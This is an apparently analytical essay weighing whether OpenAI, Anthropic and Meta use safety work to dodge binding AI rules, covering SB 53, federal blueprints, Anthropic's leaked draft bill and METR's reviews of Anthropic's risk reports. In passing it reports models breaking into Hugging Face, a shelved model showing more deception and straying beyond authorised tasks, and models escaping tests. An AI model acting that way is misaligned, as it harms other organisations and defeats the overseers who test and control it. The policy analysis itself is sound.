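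Candidates should ask for the exit papers as well as the employment contract, since OpenAI's restrictions were in the exit papers. A lawyer can look for a ban on criticism, a ban on mentioning that ban, and any clause that lets the company cancel shares or block their sale. The vesting schedule also matters, because it is harder to leave two months before a large payment. The place of work matters too, because New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, while California's and Illinois's do. Candidates should also ask whether staff need permission to speak publicly about risk, and when the company last refused permission.

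The candidate can also look up the positions the company has taken on legislation, especially bills on audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, which would give the safety team outside support. A recruiter may know nothing about these positions, but a senior manager should. The candidate can ask why the company opposed a particular bill and which amendment would have changed its position, then compare the answer with what the company wrote to legislators at the time.

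## The procedure applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

A fair comparison requires asking the same questions about each company in the same order. What has the company funded or claimed in the name of safety? Which binding rules did it oppose or try to weaken, and when? What connects its safety work to that opposition? What has it done that would have required a much greater sacrifice from an insincere company than from a sincere one? The answers support separate findings on intent, effect and inconsistency, since a company can fail one of these tests and pass the others.

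The table gives the findings as of early December 2026. High confidence means a new document probably wouldn't reverse the finding, and moderate confidence means one easily could.

| Company | Intent: it used safety work to avoid a rule | Effect: its safety work weakened or delayed a rule | Inconsistency: its public statements conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Met for its August 2025 request to California (moderate); not shown for its grants (moderate) | Not shown (moderate) | Met for its account of SB 53 (high) |
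| Anthropic | Not shown (moderate) | Not shown (moderate) | Partly met, for its October 2026 draft bill (moderate) |
| Meta | Not shown for frontier AI (moderate) | Not shown (moderate) | Not met for frontier AI (moderate) |

### OpenAI's record on SB 53

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not name the bill. He asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had signed "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU's code of practice) or made "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency".

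OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Under its own proposal, then, OpenAI would have complied with California's rules without doing anything more.

The company had a reasonable argument. Regulators often accept each other's paperwork, and Lehane wrote that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. But he also asked the state to accept a voluntary agreement with a federal agency on its own. Letting CAISI test models for national security risks doesn't oblige a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident to the state.

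That request is the clearest case of OpenAI offering a safety pledge in place of a binding rule, and the finding on intent is based on it. Confidence in that finding is only moderate because a company that openly makes such a request may just want to avoid filing the same report twice.

The letter also warned about the burden on start-ups. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a post about the letter the next day, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." That burden is a good reason to exempt start-ups, as SB 53 does, but not OpenAI.

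News reports disagree about OpenAI's position on SB 53. Engadget dates its opposition to 2024, before the bill existed, probably because OpenAI sent a letter headed "OPPOSE" about SB 1047 that August. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* lists OpenAI and Meta among the most vocal opponents of SB 53, while Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* repeats a Politico report that neither publicly opposed it. OpenAI never said that it opposed SB 53, but it asked for an exemption that would have covered itself.

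| Date | What OpenAI did | A fair entry in its position record |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | Asked Newsom to accept federal or EU agreements in place of state duties | Tried to weaken state rules, without naming the bill |
| Late September 2025 | Said it was "pleased" after Newsom signed SB 53 | Welcomed the law once it had passed |
| By 10 October 2025 | Said it had "worked to improve" the bill | Disputed |
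| February 2026 | Denied breaking the law with a new model | Unresolved |
| 21 August 2026 | Asked California to extend the law to models in training | Supported a stronger law |
| 9 September 2026 | Said it "has supported" SB 53 | Misleading about 2025 |

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). OpenAI had not endorsed it, but Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

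Lehane then wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that this claim helped persuade Nathan Calvin of Encode to go public. Calvin said that a subpoena OpenAI issued in its lawsuit with Elon Musk had demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon of OpenAI disputed this account and posted an excerpt that he said showed every request for documents. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the company's conduct, "this doesn't seem great."

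The subpoena is evidence that OpenAI treated a small critic harshly while the bill was pending. It doesn't show much about why OpenAI pays for safety research, and Calvin himself called some of that research "worthy of genuine praise", so the finding on intent does not cover the company's grants.

### The alleged breach and the change of heart

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

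OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company also had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high-risk level, but was treating it as high-risk anyway. OpenAI was therefore much more cautious in classifying the model than in deciding what the classification required.

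California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. But if California had accepted the August letter's proposal to count a federal agreement as compliance, the Midas Project would have had no state law to invoke.

For the same reason, the finding on effect is "not shown". OpenAI accepts that SB 53 applies to it, and the law kept its duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents, so the company did not get what it asked for. Amendments from the last weeks of negotiation could still change the finding.

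SB 53 was too narrow to cover the July 2026 accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in triggered no disclosure rule, and OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the most dangerous level in OpenAI's own framework, at which the company must add safeguards before continuing development.

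On 21 August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. The request was real, but the monitoring would look only for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely describes the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover a model that lied to its testers without touching anyone else's computers, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

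In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the request could create a "moat" because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the monitoring. He added that the protections might also be necessary. The moat is less of a concern while the law exempts smaller companies.

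### "Has supported"

OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

A change of mind can explain why a company's position differs from last year's, but it can't make a false claim about last year's position true. Lehane's sentence is accurate only if "supported" refers to the period after SB 53 became law, and few readers would take it that way. Later in the same statement, he admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four other California bills it was now backing. He could easily have made the same admission about SB 53. A claim to have supported a safety law is a claim about safety, so the finding of inconsistency stands with high confidence.

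OpenAI's four new endorsements are weaker evidence of its stance on binding rules than they look, because all four bills had already passed the legislature. By Lehane's own description, only SB 1119, on children and chatbots, would put new duties directly on a company like OpenAI. AB 1864 would bind companies that make synthetic genes, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and SB 813 would set up a way to designate organisations that assess AI risks. Newsom signed AB 1405, and the state has until January 2029 to open its register of auditors, according to IAPP. OpenAI's support for independent audits in a Massachusetts bill is better evidence, because that bill was still pending.

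OpenAI has at least become clearer about which bills it supports. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom named no bill, but its letter to him a year later had the bill number SB 1119 and the word "SUPPORT" in its heading.

### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, gives the fullest account of the law the company wants. Large developers would undergo annual independent audits, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", a change from April, when OpenAI backed SB 3444 in Illinois. The most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

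CAISI could recommend changes to a model but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, using invented numbers, if five companies each released eight models a year and CAISI could evaluate 25 of the 40, the other 15 could lawfully be released without a federal evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also says the requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

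OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, with the federal framework "in place". A statute can be in place long before an agency is ready to carry it out, and the evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap in which state laws no longer apply and the federal system doesn't work yet. It adds that the blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined and reduces liability to a single principle.

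In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz thought the plan far exceeded expectations and, with good details, might be the minimum that someone worried about extinction could accept. He had few objections to a test with a deadline and no automatic veto, and he expected the government to act anyway if the results were alarming enough. But he worried that Congress would dilute the plan, accept preemption and never return to the subject.

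OpenAI described the limits of its blueprint openly, so the blueprint is not safetywashing. It would become so if the company told legislators that it amounted to government control of dangerous releases. On the ladder of demands, the blueprint reaches outside audits and mentions liability, but it stops short of letting a government decide whether a release goes ahead.

The company has since shifted its position. In July Lehane warned that states should not "conduct highly technical reviews", and in September he backed SB 813 while still preferring federal assessments. He also asked governments to set safety standards for when development "should slow or stop", but did not say who would enforce them.

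Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI cares less about whether states or Congress make the rules than about who drafts them. This fits all these positions, including the super PAC money from the company's president. If the theory is right, OpenAI should reject strong bills that it had no hand in writing. Lehane wrote in September that the company would back serious proposals even when they were "not exactly what we would have designed", so its response to the three bills before Congress is a good test.

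### What OpenAI gave up

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

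No law obliged OpenAI to hold the model back, and a month without a new model is expensive for a company that competes on having the best one. The delay is therefore much stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than a grant. But a purely commercial company might have done the same, because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product and OpenAI had recently had to explain how its models broke into another firm. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

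The same doubt applies to OpenAI's other costly acts. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and later paused some work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as describing "great cost and delays to frontier research". But these pauses followed an accident that had embarrassed the company, so they may have been damage control. OpenAI's endorsement of audits in Illinois is harder to explain that way because it came in May, two months before the accident, though the bill was by then likely to pass.

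### Anthropic's two positions on blocking a model

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta and OpenAI praised the law afterwards without openly endorsing it. The bill required little change from Anthropic, which wrote in its endorsement that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Senator Scott Wiener's office also said the bill codified voluntary commitments. Johnston thinks SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it.

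OpenAI already had a similar framework, so the bill would have been about as easy for it to comply with as for Anthropic, but OpenAI asked for a way out. Anthropic also lost goodwill in Washington by supporting state rules, as David Sacks's attack showed. Its endorsement of the bill is decent evidence of sincerity, but only about a weak rule.

The company asked for much more in June 2026, when it called to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, the company wanted Congress to require independent safety tests and to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the proposed tests to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The draft bill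 that leaked in October was much less demanding.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, plus private auditors | CAISI could only recommend changes | Overridden |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Independent evaluators | It could block or reverse the release of a model that failed | Kept unless the federal law is rigorous |
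| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that mass harm was imminent | Mostly overridden |

The criticism concerns specific provisions of the draft. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

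Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, does require standards and licensing.

Anthropic has an innocent explanation for part of this. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. After that, the company may reasonably want a judge to check the executive's decisions. But the suspension doesn't explain why the judge should weigh only one side's harms, or why evaluators should certify themselves. It also doesn't explain why the draft would, as Hashim reports, stop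 state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, since the states had done nothing to Anthropic.

A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". That description is hard to reconcile with the draft, which allows blocking only after a court has found an imminent risk of mass harm. The month before the leak, Dario Amodei had said that AI agents might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. If he believes that, it is strange for the company to ask for a law that regulators can't update.

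The finding of inconsistency is only partial because the text was a discussion draft. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though weaker than the Act. The Act is itself an imperfect standard of comparison. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged the June draft it grew out of to be worse than nothing as written, because that draft overrode so many state laws.

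Anthropic's weak draft would let a court stop a release, which OpenAI's blueprint would not. But the draft would also remove powers that federal agencies and states have now, while OpenAI did not propose to remove any from federal agencies. A critic who calls either proposal weaker should say which difference matters more.

Neither the intent nor the effect of safetywashing has been shown in Anthropic's case. The charge would be that legislators trust the company on safety because of its research, so they might mistake a weak bill from Anthropic for a strong one. That is plausible, and Hashim feared that the bill could close off stronger rules. But by December Congress had three proposals that go further, and no legislator is known to have dropped one because of Anthropic's draft.

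### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety claims also need checking, because a company can support good laws and still exaggerate how safe its models are. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For a March review, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its original review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

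In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

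Anyone who quotes the low-risk conclusion as proof that Anthropic's safeguards work therefore overstates it. The conclusion will also become outdated as the models improve. Some secrecy is legitimate in a report about security, but METR saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its favor, Anthropic supplied the material that made these criticisms possible and kept cooperating after the May review, which an insincere company would have found much harder. Mowshowitz notes in his summary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's August risk report also disclosed embarrassing facts, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

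None of this links the research to opposition to a rule. Anthropic has asked for mandatory outside testing, and nobody has produced a letter in which it cites its own risk reports as a reason not to require that testing. The closest example is Amodei's remark about SB 1047 that evaluation science was too immature for a prescriptive law, but he was referring to the whole field's tests.

### Meta as a control

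Meta makes fewer claims about the safety of its frontier models than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and it has fought regulation as hard as anyone. It lobbied against SB 1047, refused to sign the EU code, announced two large super PACs and opposed New York's bill through trade associations. These actions are open to criticism, but the charge of safetywashing mostly fails because Meta has made few safety claims that its lobbying could contradict.

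This makes Meta useful for judging the other two, because anything Meta also does is weak evidence of their sincerity. Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, so OpenAI's similar remark is almost no evidence of its sincerity. According to Constantin, Meta disclosed that its models had broken out of tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Meta also took part in the study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), together with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so working with METR is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic stands apart because it kept giving METR its own risk reports to criticise.

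Anthropic and OpenAI took steps that Meta did not match, and these are more informative. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. Both companies have published plans that, whatever their faults, would increase the companies' own duties.

The comparison is imperfect because Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which is a safety pledge, and Meta has publicised years of Instagram grants for research on well-being. The findings in the table therefore apply only to frontier AI. Meta does have a safety programme to advertise on teenagers and social media, and a critic alleging safetywashing there would need to find Meta citing that programme against a child-safety bill.

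Meta claims the least of the three companies and gets the cleanest findings, which is a somewhat perverse result. A clean finding means only that Meta did not present its opposition to binding rules as safety work.

### Where two fair judges would differ

Two careful people could accept every date above and still disagree about whether OpenAI is sincere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both start with a 50% chance that it is, and agree that 30% of sincere companies and 70% of insincere ones would have written the August 2025 letter. The letter lowers both estimates to 30%. They then disagree about the shelved model. One thinks a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to shelve it, which raises that person's estimate to 46%. The other thinks almost any company would hold back a model that deceives people and ignores its limits, so a sincere company would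 be only 1.2 times as likely to shelve it. That person's estimate rises to just 34%.

The internal record of the release decision would mostly settle the question. The sceptical judge is right if OpenAI's commercial managers also wanted to hold the model back. If they wanted to release it and the safety staff overruled them, the company made a real sacrifice for safety.

The evidence on SB 53 lacks whatever wording OpenAI's lobbyists sent to Wiener and Newsom in August and September 2025. Lehane says the company improved the bill, while Calvin says the company tried to gut it. Marked-up drafts would show which clauses OpenAI wanted to add or delete. They might also raise the finding on effect, if they showed that a duty disappeared from the bill after OpenAI pointed to its federal agreement.

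With Anthropic, the disagreement is about how much the leaked October draft reveals. One assessor would say that it outweighs the June framework, because a company shows what it really wants when it thinks nobody is watching. Another would say that lawyers draft defensively, that two of the company's models had just been taken off the market, and that a first draft may not reflect its final position. The revised bill should help settle this. If evaluators still certify themselves and the judge still weighs only the harm of blocking a model, the harsher reading is probably correct, and the partial finding of inconsistency should become a full one. The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report would help answer the separate question of whether the company has overstated its monitoring.

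The judges would argue about whether signing an accord and paying for Instagram research is enough of a safety claim for Meta to be charged with safetywashing. Meta's letters and testimony on child-safety bills would settle the question. If Meta cited the grants there as a reason to wait, it belongs in the same category as OpenAI in August 2025. If it argued only about cost and free speech, it was doing ordinary lobbying.
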